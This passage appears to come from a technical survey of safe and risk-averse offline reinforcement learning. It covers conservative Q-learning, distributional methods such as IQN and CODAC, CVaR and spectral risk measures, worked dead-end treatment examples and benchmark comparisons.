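The theoretical conditions for safety are weaker. If the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay among them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will do so with high probability, even if the reward is wrong. Li and colleagues tested this on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with labelled safety costs, by deleting every transition with a cost and running ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised safe method on each task, though costs stayed high in tasks that involve moving in a circle.

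Dead ends make this kind of filtering dangerous. In the five-state example, deleting the transitions into failure leaves D with only the transitions in which the patient stays in D. In the filtered record, D then looks like a state that nobody leaves and where nothing bad happens, so an agent with a survival instinct would favor it. To prevent this, the designer would have to delete D itself, which requires knowing that D is a dead end. The link between length and success can also be reversed in hospital data, where a short record may mean a quick recovery.

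### When a rare action is a good one

The main objection to CQL is that it treats rarely tried actions as bad. Suppose a3 is a new drug that always works, and the 2 per cent of patients who received it all recovered. Its target of 0 is now correct, but the numbers CQL uses are the same as before, so it still gives a3 a value of −0.55 and recommends a1. As a result, 5 per cent of patients die unnecessarily.

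More data wouldn't help unless someone also lowered β. The correction depends on the share of patients who received a3, so it is the same for 20 patients out of 1,000 as for 20,000 out of a million. In theory, β should shrink as the dataset grows, but the same β applies to every rare treatment, whether it has 20,000 well-documented cases or only three.

A strong penalty can also worsen the ranking of common actions. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the penalty weight on Cube Double, a simulated task with two cubes. The weight that kept the policy closest to the recorded actions did not give the highest success rate. The proposed explanation is that an excessive penalty lowers all the values and reduces the differences between them, so the policy can no longer distinguish good actions from mediocre ones.

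Methods that learn only from recorded actions are also too conservative, according to *Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper reintroduces some of the learned policy's own actions when training the value function.

The case for accepting these losses depends on the assumption that the finished policy will run unchanged, with no chance to correct a wrong estimate. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field's preference for conservatism to this assumption. The assumption fits tasks with dead ends better than it fits most tasks, because a later correction can't help a patient who has already entered a dead end.

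### Penalising only the actions that look harmful

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to separate promising unfamiliar actions from harmful ones. Their method, DOSER, adds noise to an action and asks a diffusion model trained on the logged data to restore the original. A large error marks the action as unfamiliar. Another network then predicts the state the action would lead to. If that state is unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the state predicted for the best familiar action, DOSER pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible return. Otherwise, DOSER gives the action a bonus.

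DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 83.3 for IQL. When Wang and colleagues kept the diffusion model but penalised all unfamiliar actions alike, instead of penalising them selectively, the average was still about 91.6. Most of the improvement over CQL must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as better detection of unfamiliar actions.

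The selective step also brings back some of the original risk. To judge a3 at H, DOSER would have to use a record in which nobody took a3 to predict where it leads. If it correctly predicts D, it penalises a3. If it predicts an ordinary state from which most patients recover, it may give the fatal action a bonus. Wang and colleagues name the accuracy of the predicted states as a limitation, and average scores on walking robots are weak evidence of how often such a mistake would occur.

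### Using several recorded steps at once

CQL computes its target from one recorded step and an estimate of the value of what follows. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's penalty but uses up to five recorded steps in the target, with less weight on the later ones. The parameter λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the security condition, sets how much weight the recorded steps after the first receive. In the exact case, without the penalty, the resulting values are those of a policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise.

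False values then have less influence on earlier decisions. Suppose the network gives the unlogged a3 a value of 0 in the original record, where a1 is at 70 per cent and a2 at 30. A one-step target for "through" at S would be 0, meaning no risk. With λ = 0.5, half of the target comes from what doctors did at H, and the target falls to about −0.08. At H, a3 still looks best, so the penalty is still necessary, but a milder one may be enough.

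Mixing in the behaviour policy can do harm when that policy is poor. Even if the learner's values at H are all correct and it would always take a1, setting λ = 0.5 produces a target calculated as if 15 per cent of patients received a2. The estimated risk of "through" is then 10.25 per cent, slightly above the 10 per cent for "around", so the learner rejects the plan that could have halved the number of deaths. Kim and Oh acknowledge that one-step targets can be better with low-quality data.

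On 15 locomotion datasets, their method scored a total of 1252.1, against 1010.2 for CQL. On the six maze tasks it scored 397.6, against 303.6 for CQL and 378.0 for IQL, though CQL did better on one of the two smallest mazes (84.0 against 68.6). Their method was also much less sensitive to β than CQL on the walking robot's tasks, where small changes in β can greatly change CQL's results. This matters offline because nobody can test several values of β on real patients to see which policy works best.

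## Estimating the distribution of outcomes and its worst part

Conservative Q-learning corrects estimates of the average return, but when two actions have the same average, one can still be much more dangerous than the other. Suppose the return is the number of days a patient spends at home in the 100 days after treatment. Drug A always gives 90 days. Drug B gives 100 days to nine patients in ten and kills the tenth immediately. Both drugs average 90 days, so even a perfect Q-function assigns them the same value. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the probabilities of all possible returns, so it can distinguish the two drugs.

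### From one value to a distribution

The return distribution $Z^\pi(s,a)$ describes the random return after action a in state s when policy π makes all later decisions. Its mean is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of the Bellman equation for whole distributions:

$$Z^\pi(s,a)\;\overset{D}{=}\;r+\gamma Z^\pi(s',a')$$

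The D means that the two sides have the same distribution. The right-hand side is random because the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on can all vary.

In the failure problem, the return is −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. At the junction H, action a2 leads to success with probability 0.6 and to the dead end D with probability 0.4. The ordinary Bellman equation averages the two returns to −0.4, although each patient's return is either 0 or −1. The distributional equation keeps both returns and their probabilities.

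For a fixed policy and γ below 1, repeated updates with this equation converge to the true distribution. If the learner also improves its policy, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always returns 0, and the other returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.01. If the estimates for the second action are 0.02 too low, the learner prefers the first, and the distribution passed back to earlier states changes from an even chance of about 1 or −1 to a certain 0.

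### Learning quantiles

A program can represent a distribution by its *quantile function*:

$$F_Z^{-1}(\tau)=\min\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\tau\}$$

For τ = 0.1, the quantile function gives the lowest return z such that at least 10 per cent of returns are at or below z. For a2, it is −1 up to τ = 0.4 and 0 above that.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, learn quantiles with a lopsided loss. If θ is the current estimate and z is an observed return, the loss is

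$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta)=(z-\theta)\,\bigl(\tau-\mathbb{1}(z<\theta)\bigr)$$

An estimate that is too low costs τ per unit of error, and one that is too high costs 1 − τ. For τ = 0.1, guessing too high is therefore nine times as expensive as guessing too low, which pushes the estimate towards the bad end. (The expectile in implicit Q-learning works similarly but squares the errors.)

Suppose the estimate for a2 is −0.5 at every level. At τ = 0.3, deaths (40 per cent of patients) pull it down with total strength 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and recoveries pull it up with 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the estimate falls to −1, the correct value at that level. At τ = 0.6, the downward pull is 0.16 and the upward pull is 0.36, so the estimate rises to 0, which is also correct.

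In practice, the researchers square small errors to make the loss smooth near zero. Their network has one output for each level in a fixed set.

### How an implicit quantile network works

An *implicit quantile network* (IQN) takes the level τ as an extra input, so one network can estimate any quantile. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018), the network converts τ into 64 cosines, passes these through a small trainable layer and multiplies the result, element by element, with its features of the state. The final layers then output $Z_\tau(s,a)$ for every action.

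1. Take a stored transition (s, a, r, s′).
2. Draw N levels $\tau_i$ for the current state and N′ levels $\tau'_j$ for the next state, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Choose the next action a′, usually the one with the highest average over K sampled returns.
4. Compare every current quantile with every target:
$$\delta_{ij}=r+\gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a')-Z_{\tau_i}(s,a)$$
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the quantile loss, added up over i and averaged over j:
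$$\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N'}\rho_{\tau_i}(\delta_{ij})$$

A program samples a return from the trained network by drawing τ between 0 and 1 and evaluating $Z_\tau(s,a)$. It can repeat this to get more returns without running new episodes.

On six Atari games, eight levels on each side were enough for most of the long-term benefit. On all 57 games, the median score was 218 per cent of the human level, compared with 79 per cent for DQN. Learning the distribution helped even though the agent chose actions only by their mean returns. But these agents collected their own data. Offline, the third step still picks the action with the highest estimated value from a set that may include actions missing from the data.

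### Value at risk and CVaR

*Value at risk* at level α, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, is the α-quantile of the return. It marks where the worst fraction α of outcomes ends but ignores how bad those outcomes are. CVaR is their average:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 90 days for drug A and 0 for drug B. CVaR equals the mean return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches 0 (*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, 2025).

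In their test on the Life-Gate grid, Killian and colleagues draw 1,000 returns for each action and set α = 0.1, so the CVaR is the average of the lowest 100. Action a1 at H fails 5 per cent of the time, so about 50 of its 1,000 returns are −1 and the rest are 0. The lowest 100 therefore consist of about 50 failures and 50 successes, and their average is about −0.5.

Averaging all returns at or below the value at risk is a common shortcut, but it gives a badly wrong answer here. The 100th-lowest return is 0, so the shortcut includes all 1,000 returns and gives −0.05, the ordinary mean. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, gives an example with financial losses of 0, 10 and 50, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The shortcut gives an average loss of 20 for the worst tenth instead of the correct 30, because it includes all the cases with a loss of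 10 when only a third of them belong in that tenth.

The sampled figure for a1 also varies by chance, typically by about 0.07 in either direction. Drawing τ only between 0 and α, as Dabney and colleagues do for CVaR, puts all 1,000 draws in the tail and reduces the variation to about 0.016. But more draws can't correct errors in the network. The network's output changes continuously with τ, so it can only approximate the jump from −1 to 0, and some sampled returns will be values such as −0.3 that no episode can have.

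### When the return has only two values

In the failure problem, CVaR has a simple formula. Let p be the probability of failure. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of failures, so the CVaR is −1. If p is smaller, failures make up p/α of the worst fraction and successes fill the rest. Together,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=-\min\Bigl(1,\frac p\alpha\Bigr)$$

The same result follows from another standard definition of CVaR, which is also useful for finding policies:

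$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\Bigl\{\,b+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(Z-b,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

When the return is either −1 or 0, the expression in braces increases until b = −1, is linear between b = −1 and b = 0, and never increases after that. Its maximum is therefore either at b = −1, where it equals −1, or at b = 0, where it equals −p/α. The larger of these two values is −min(1, p/α).

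For the three actions at H, with the best available choices afterwards, this gives:

| Action | Probability of failure | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| a2 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1 | −0.8 |
| a3 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.1, a2 and a3 have the same CVaR, although 60 per cent of patients survive a2 and nobody survives a3. If a1 were unavailable, choosing the action with the highest CVaR would not favour a2 over a3. A small α helps distinguish low risks from moderate ones, but not a high risk from certain death.

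With exact values, CVaR also adds no information to the mean here. Two actions with the same mean have the same p and therefore the same distribution, so, unlike in the two-drug example, CVaR can't reveal a danger that the mean doesn't show. It only magnifies small risks and treats all risks above α alike, so in a dead-end alarm it acts much like a stricter threshold.

### Randomness and ignorance

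A return distribution describes the randomness that would remain even if the decision process were known perfectly. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure uncertainty about the environment. Either can be large when the other is small. With data from 100,000 patients who received a2, its risk can be estimated almost exactly, but the distribution is still wide because some patients recover and others die. If nobody received a3, the data contain no information about its effects, but the network may still output a return of 0 at every level.

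According to that output, a3 is certain to succeed. Its CVaR is 0, the best possible value, and choosing a smaller α doesn't lower it because the whole distribution is at 0. The quantiles for a3 come from the same kind of extrapolation as an ordinary Q-value.

Scarce data cause a similar problem for recorded actions. Suppose that in some state an action leads to death 5 per cent of the time, and the record contains 30 patients who received it. There is a 21 per cent chance that none of them died, in which case the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, although the true value is −0.5. Even if the record is representative, the estimate averages the outcomes of only three patients, the worst tenth of the 30.

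Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this leads to overconfidence. The learned distribution leaves out the randomness in which data were collected, so it can be far too favourable for a rare action. Even a risk-averse policy can therefore take large risks on the actions with the least data. To correct this, Ma and colleagues lower every quantile for these actions, as the next section describes.

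### Risk over a whole episode and risk at each step

When an episode involves several decisions, CVaR can be applied in more than one way. A *static* risk measure applies it once, to the total return from the start of the episode. An *iterated* one applies it anew in every state, by choosing the action with the highest CVaR for the return still to come. The iterated version is easy to add to an IQN because only the rule for choosing actions changes. Dabney and colleagues tried this version on six Atari games. It clearly improved average scores in two, perhaps because cautious agents stay alive longer, but the most cautious setting lowered scores in two others.

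Lim and Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that the iterated version can optimise the wrong objective. Here is one of their counterexamples, with numbers and a medical setting added. A first treatment cures 70 per cent of patients, for a return of 1. For the other 30 per cent, the doctor can try a second treatment, which also cures 70 per cent of them and does nothing for the rest, or give a drug that always brings a slight improvement, worth 0.05. Let α = 0.2.

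For a patient who needs a second decision, the second treatment fails 30 per cent of the time, so its worst fifth consists entirely of failures and has a CVaR of 0. The drug has a CVaR of 0.05, and the iterated rule chooses it. Seen from the start, the comparison is very different:

| Plan after a failed first treatment | Total return | CVaR of the total return |
|---|---|---|
| Second treatment | 0 with probability 0.09, otherwise 1 | 0.55 |
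| Drug | 0.05 with probability 0.30, otherwise 1 | 0.05 |

Patients who reach the second decision have already been unlucky, and only 9 per cent of all patients would be unlucky twice. But the iterated rule treats a bad outcome at the second decision as if it were as common as one from the start.

A third possibility, *dynamic* CVaR, is the CVaR of the next reward plus the CVaR of everything after it. For α = 0.5, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it as assuming that the worst half of the possible transitions happens at every step. If each of ten steps has a good and a bad transition with equal probability, dynamic CVaR depends only on the sequence with ten bad ones, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Lim and Malik point out that it is too optimistic in other problems, and show that the iterated rule can fail to optimise it.

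Static CVaR is easier to interpret but harder to optimise. Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 method uses the formula with b above. For a fixed b, it searches for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below b, then resets b to the α-quantile of that policy's return, and repeats. The shortfall depends on the rewards so far, so the policy has to keep track of them. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that most methods that adjust a policy directly consider only policies based on the current state, which are not sufficient in general.

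This complication does not arise in the dead-end problems because there is no reward until the end. With b = 0, the expected shortfall is the probability of failure, so a policy that minimises this probability also has the best static CVaR at every α. The iterated rule can still choose a worse action when two actions tie. Suppose 10 per cent of patients reach a state where only a2 and a3 are available, and all others recover. With a2, 4 per cent of all patients die and the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is −0.4. With a3, 10 per cent die and the CVaR is −1. The iterated rule gives both actions a value of −1, so it may choose either.

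The drawback of a static measure is that the plan it favors at the start can stop looking best halfway through. In the example with two treatments, a doctor who recalculates CVaR after the first treatment fails would switch to the drug. Whether switching is a mistake depends on whose risk counts. A hospital comparing plans for future patients has reason to judge them by total return, while a patient whose first treatment has already failed may care only about what happens next.

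### Static spectral risk measures

CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction α, so a policy can get the best possible CVaR while wasting easy gains elsewhere. *Spectral risk measures* instead give every quantile a weight:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(Z)=\int_0^1 F_Z^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

The weights φ(u) must integrate to 1 and never increase as u rises, so worse outcomes count at least as much as better ones. CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to the worst fraction α of outcomes and zero to the rest. *Mean-CVaR* gives a weight of ω to the mean and 1 − ω to CVaR.

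*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) presents an algorithm that optimises these measures for the total return. It uses the return distribution at the start of the episode to set a weight for each total return, improves the policy for those weights, and repeats both steps. As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, the policy keeps track of the rewards so far. In the idealised algorithm, the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, though this doesn't guarantee the best possible policy.

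They extended the approach to fixed datasets in a second paper, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025). One test used a simulator of HIV treatment, in which a policy sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random. The objective gave a weight of 0.4 to the mean return and 0.6 to the mean of the worst tenth of returns. The data were collected while a policy was trained to 40 per cent of an expert's performance. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

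| Method | Risk measure | Mean | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC-MC | static | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| TD3BC | none | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| OAC-MC | static | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| AWAC | none | 46.7 | 3.5 |
| CODAC | iterated | 49.1 | 10.9 |
| ORAAC | iterated | 35.0 | 1.9 |

In the worst tenth of cases, TD3BC-MC scored four times as high as CODAC, the method of Ma and colleagues, but most of this lead comes from the underlying algorithm, since plain TD3BC, which has no risk measure, scored 37.3. It is fairer to compare each static method with its own base algorithm. The static objective added 6.4 points to TD3BC's score in the worst tenth and 6.8 to AWAC's, and it raised both means. Moghimi and Ku suggest that CODAC did poorly because its penalty and its iterated risk measure together made it too cautious to reach high-reward states.

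They compared static and iterated measures with the same base algorithm only in a simulated trading task, where the agent could collect new data. The iterated version was more conservative and had lower average returns.

The benefit was less consistent on simulated robots with random penalties. With a fixed dataset for the walking robot, the static objective raised TD3BC's average over the worst fifth of returns from 69.8 to 81.9. On Hopper, it lowered this average from 56.6 to 43.4, even though the policy was trained to avoid bad outcomes. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to noise: the lowest quantiles are estimated from the fewest samples, so an objective that weights them most relies most on the noisiest estimates.

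## Lower bounds on the whole return distribution

Conservative Q-learning lowers the average return it predicts for rare actions. An implicit quantile network predicts the whole distribution of returns but has no such safeguard, so it may predict certain success for an action that never appears in the data. Ma and colleagues combined the two approaches in Conservative Offline Distributional Actor-Critic (CODAC), which lowers every predicted quantile of the return for rare actions. If the estimated quantiles are all below the true ones, the mean, CVaR and any other weighted average of quantiles will also be too low.

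### One shift for every quantile

In each round of training, CODAC looks for the distribution Z that minimises

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,(s,a)}\bigl[c_0(s,a)\,F^{-1}_{Z(s,a)}(\tau)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\int_0^1\bigl|F^{-1}_{Z(s,a)}(\tau)-y_\tau(s,a)\bigr|^p\,d\tau$$

Here $y_\tau$ is the τ-quantile of the Bellman target, $c_0$ sets how strongly to penalise each action, and p is any number above 1. With p = 2, one action contributes $\beta c_0\,q+(q-y_\tau)^2$ at level τ, where q is the quantile to be chosen. Setting the derivative to zero gives

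$$q=y_\tau-\tfrac12\beta\,c_0(s,a)$$

The shift doesn't depend on τ, so each update moves all of an action's quantiles by the same amount. Ma and colleagues set $c_0$ to $\mu/\pi_b-1$, the same factor as in CQL.

Take again the record that wrongly lists every a3 patient as recovered (a1, a2 and a3 make up 70, 28 and 2 per cent of the choices at H). With μ uniform and β = 0.07, the shifts are the same as CQL's corrections were:

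| Action | Shift | Possible returns after the shift | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | +0.02 | −0.98 or 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| a2 | −0.01 | −1.01 or −0.01 | −0.41 | −1.01 |
| a3 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 |

No episode can have a return of −0.55. The shift lowers the distribution for a3 without widening it, so the outcome of a3 still looks certain, only worse.

This matters when the learner is cautious, because aversion to risk can make it more vulnerable to false certainty. Action a1 is well ahead on the mean but only narrowly ahead on CVaR, which magnifies the known 5 per cent risk of a1, while a3 appears to have no risk at all. If β were 0.035, a1 would still have the higher mean, but the CVaR of a3 would be −0.27 against −0.49 for a1. The cautious learner would choose a3 and every patient would die. In this example, ranking a1 above a3 takes a penalty ten times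 as strong with CVaR as with the mean (β above about 0.062 instead of 0.006).

### What the theorem guarantees

How large the shift must be depends on how much data there is. If an action occurs n(s,a) times in a state, Ma and colleagues define

$$\Delta(s,a)=\frac1\zeta\left(\frac{5m\,\ln(4mk/\delta)}{n(s,a)}\right)^{1/2}$$

where m is the number of states, k is the number of actions, and ζ is the smallest slope of the true distribution function. If the downward shift is at least Δ(s,a) for every state and action, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

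$$F^{-1}_{\tilde Z^\pi(s,a)}(\tau)\;\le\;F^{-1}_{Z^\pi(s,a)}(\tau)$$

for every recorded state, every action and every level τ. The left side is CODAC's estimate once the updates have converged, and the right side is the true quantile.

The proof starts from the fact that an observed distribution function is close to the true one when there are many observations. An error of ε in the height of the function becomes an error of at most ε/ζ in a quantile. An error of b in each update adds up to b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ), so a shift that covers the error in every update also covers the total.

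This requires a lot of data. In a problem with five states, three actions and returns between 0 and 1, ζ can't exceed 1, so with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 observations of an action, Δ is at least 0.42, almost half the range of possible returns. Reducing Δ to 0.05 takes at least 71,000 observations per action. The shifts also accumulate. With γ = 0.99, lowering the quantiles by 0.1 at every step of an endless episode lowers the final estimate by 10.

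The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The record contains every action in every recorded state.
- The true distribution function is smooth and strictly increasing, with a slope of at least ζ everywhere.
- The discount factor is below 1.
- The learner can represent any smooth distribution exactly, which rules out function approximation with a neural network.

The undiscounted failure problem violates the first three conditions, even in the tabular case. Nobody took a3 in the original record, so n is zero. The return is either −1 or 0, so its distribution function jumps at those two values and is flat between them, which makes ζ zero. Setting γ = 1 makes the factor 1/(1 − γ) infinite, as it does for CQL. Ma and colleagues suggest giving unlogged actions a very small recorded frequency, which makes the formula finite but adds no information about those actions. The theorem is also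 about evaluating one fixed policy, while the practical algorithm keeps changing its policy.

The theorem also requires $c_0$ to be positive for every action, but $\mu/\pi_b-1$ is negative for common ones, so the table's quantiles for a1 are above their true values. Ma and colleagues note that adding a constant to every $c_0$ fixes this. But the constant also acts like a penalty on each step, which counts against longer routes. The practical loss in their paper omits the constant.

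A further theorem shows that, with a large enough β, the estimated gap between familiar and unfamiliar actions is at least as wide as the true one. At any level τ, the shift averages zero over the recorded actions, since $\sum_a(\mu-\pi_b)=0$. Over the actions that μ picks, the average shift is downward, by the same argument as for CQL's lower bound. In the example, this average downward shift is 0.18, so the gap between the average estimates for the two groups widens by 0.18 at every level. The theorem covers only averages over actions, so a single unfamiliar action can still be overestimated.

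### The practical loss

CODAC's practical version replaces μ with a softened maximum, as CQL does, but applies it to quantiles:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{s}\log\sum_a\exp F^{-1}_{Z(s,a)}(\tau)-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}F^{-1}_{Z(s,a)}(\tau)\Bigr]+\text{quantile loss}$$

Implicit quantile networks use the same quantile loss. This loss trains the *critic*, the network that estimates returns. A second network, the *actor*, learns to choose actions with a high estimated mean or, in the cautious version, a high CVaR. Each update applies the penalty at a single random level to save computation. With continuous actions the sum has infinitely many terms, so the program estimates it from ten random actions and ten actions drawn from the current policy.

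In this version the shift varies by level, because the softened maximum compares actions separately at each one. In the record with the false recoveries, the weight on a3 is 0.58 for the lowest 5 per cent of levels, where both other actions show deaths, 0.42 from there to the 40 per cent level, and 0.33 above that. The penalty on a3 is therefore largest where a3 looks safest compared with the other actions, which should help a cautious learner.

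The actor's estimate of CVaR is rough because each update draws 32 random quantile levels, and at α = 0.1 only about three of them fall in the worst tenth.

### Staying close to the data instead

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already published another method, Offline Risk-Averse Actor-Critic (O-RAAC). It also learns the return distribution, but it doesn't lower the estimates. Instead, it keeps the policy close to the recorded actions:

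$$\pi(s)=b+\kappa\,\xi(s,b)$$

In O-RAAC, a generative model trained on the recorded data proposes an action b, and a second network, ξ, adjusts it to increase CVaR. The parameter κ limits the size of the adjustment. BCQ has a similar design but picks the best of several proposals, whereas O-RAAC draws only one, so the quality of the recorded actions matters even more in O-RAAC.

A simulated car shows the effect of the risk measure when the agent trains on fresh data without imitation. The car loses 10 points per step and gains 370 on reaching its goal. Above a speed limit, each step carries a 20 per cent chance of losing another 25 points. The cautious agent stayed below the limit, took 33 steps and scored 48.0. An agent that maximised the mean took 24 steps and averaged 79.8, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 15.6.

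To test O-RAAC offline, Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties to the D4RL robot data. At each step, HalfCheetah has a 10 per cent chance of a large penalty if it runs too fast, as do Hopper and the walking robot if they lean too far. On Hopper's "medium" data, which come from a partly trained agent, O-RAAC's CVaR at α = 0.1 was 1,416, compared with 674 for the behaviour policy, 727 for the generative model alone and 71 for the cautious actor alone. The method needs both parts because imitation alone repeats the risky behaviour in the data, while the actor alone exploits errors in the critic.

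### A safe route that the record did not show

Imitation works less well when the data contain few good decisions to copy. Ma and colleagues tested this with two navigation tasks in which a shortcut leads through a risky circle. In the simpler one, a point moves across a square, and each step inside the circle carries a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 50. In the other, a four-legged robot replaces the point. The data came from an online agent learning to maximise its average return. "Violations" are steps inside the circle over 100 test episodes.

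| Method | Point: mean | Point: CVaR | Point: violations | Robot: mean | Robot: CVaR | Robot: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online data collector | −7.69 | −49.9 | 94 | −866.1 | −1,422.7 | 2,247 |
| CQL | −7.51 | −43.4 | 93.4 | −967.8 | −1,887.3 | 1,854.3 |
| O-RAAC | −10.67 | −64.1 | 138.7 | −788.1 | −1,247.2 | 1,196 |
| CODAC for the mean | −8.60 | −52.0 | 108.3 | −432.7 | −847.1 | 936.0 |
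| CODAC for CVaR | −6.05 | −14.7 | 0 | −456.0 | −686.6 | 347.8 |

The cautious version of CODAC never moved the point into the circle, although Ma and colleagues report that the data contained no examples of this avoidance. Its advantage over the version that maximised the mean must come from the risk measure, since both used the same penalty and data. O-RAAC also optimised CVaR, but it imitated data full of early mistakes and risky shortcuts.

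In the point task, however, safety and average performance usually favor the same behavior. A step inside the circle loses an average of 5 extra points, while an ordinary step loses at most about 1.4, so avoiding the circle usually improves the average too. The cautious version had the best mean. The other methods failed at their own objective, perhaps because they underestimated a penalty that appears rarely in the data, and CVaR may have helped by giving that penalty more weight.

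### When optimising CVaR makes CVaR worse

Results on the robot data with random penalties were less clear. The table shows CVaR at α = 0.1. "Mixed" data contain all the data the medium agent collected during training.

| Robot and data | CQL | O-RAAC | CODAC for the mean | CODAC for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | −15.0 | 91.3 | −41.6 | −27.7 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 12.0 | 118.9 | 149.2 | 238.5 |
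| HalfCheetah, expert | −206.6 | 99.7 | 123.2 | 151.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 693.0 | 767.6 | 952.5 | 976.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | −21.4 | 524.9 | 1,457.6 | 1,449.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 886.0 | 767.4 | 1,024.0 | 986.4 |
| Walker, medium | 1,343.8 | 663.0 | 1,158.8 | 902.3 |
| Walker, mixed | −64.0 | −69.6 | 106.4 | 261.4 |
| Walker, expert | 1,868.2 | 108.9 | 2,035.4 | 1,889.4 |

One version of CODAC had the highest CVaR on seven of the nine datasets. But on four of them, the version that optimised CVaR had a lower CVaR than the version that optimised the mean. The CVaR version also scored far below CQL, which ignores risk, on the walking robot's medium data. Ma and colleagues suggest that CVaR estimates vary more and make training unstable. O-RAAC had a similar problem. In its original HalfCheetah tests, training for the worst quarter of returns gave better results in the worst tenth than training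 for the worst tenth directly.

The measurements are also noisy. Ma and colleagues ran ten test episodes for each trained policy, so the worst tenth is a single episode, and they averaged over only five training runs. Results for the same method also differ between research groups. O-RAAC's CVaR on the walking robot's expert data was 1,172 in its developers' tests and 108.9 in Ma and colleagues' tests.

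*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) tested both methods on other tasks. In one, the agent had to exchange a sum of money before a deadline at a fluctuating rate, and the training data came from a random policy. CODAC had the highest CVaR of all the methods there (67.6), while CQL scored 41.7 and O-RAAC, which had only a random policy to imitate, scored zero. In a simulation of HIV treatment, CODAC scored only 26.7, about the same as CQL, and O-RAAC scored 0.5. Rigter and colleagues think it may be hard to learn an accurate return distribution from a fixed dataset when outcomes are very random.

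They also applied random forces to Hopper and the walking robot, using 12 datasets in all. CQL had a higher CVaR than CODAC on nine of them and the same on one. O-RAAC was below CODAC on all 12. A method that estimates the mean well can therefore protect against bad outcomes better than one that targets them directly but estimates them poorly. In simulated trading, Moghimi and Ku found that CODAC matched the CVaR of their own method on data from an expert's training. On random data, CODAC and O-RAAC, which both use iterated CVaR, did worse than Moghimi and Ku's methods.

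Rigter and colleagues' own method, 1R2R, treats missing data as another source of risk. It trains several models to predict the next state and makes bad predicted outcomes more likely during training. Where data are scarce, the models disagree, so some of them predict bad outcomes and the policy learns to avoid those regions. On the HIV task, 1R2R's CVaR was 53.9, twice CODAC's.

In a simplified case, the amount by which CVaR falls is proportional to

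$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_A$ measures the randomness of outcomes and $\sigma_E$ the disagreement between models. If $\sigma_A$ is 0, a disagreement of 1 raises this quantity from 0 to 1. If $\sigma_A$ is 3, the same disagreement raises it only from 3 to 3.16. Ignorance therefore gets a much smaller penalty in situations that are already very random.

### Are the estimates really lower bounds?

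Ma and colleagues also tested CODAC's predictions for the walking robot without random penalties. They ran 100 simulated episodes from each of ten starting states and compared the average return with the critic's prediction.

| Data | CODAC: predicted | CODAC: simulated | O-RAAC: predicted | O-RAAC: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55.7 | 240.2 | 302.2 | 245.2 |
| Mixed | 97.6 | 127.1 | 770,000 | 118.2 |
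| Medium and expert | 39.7 | 370.0 | 322.2 | 68.2 |

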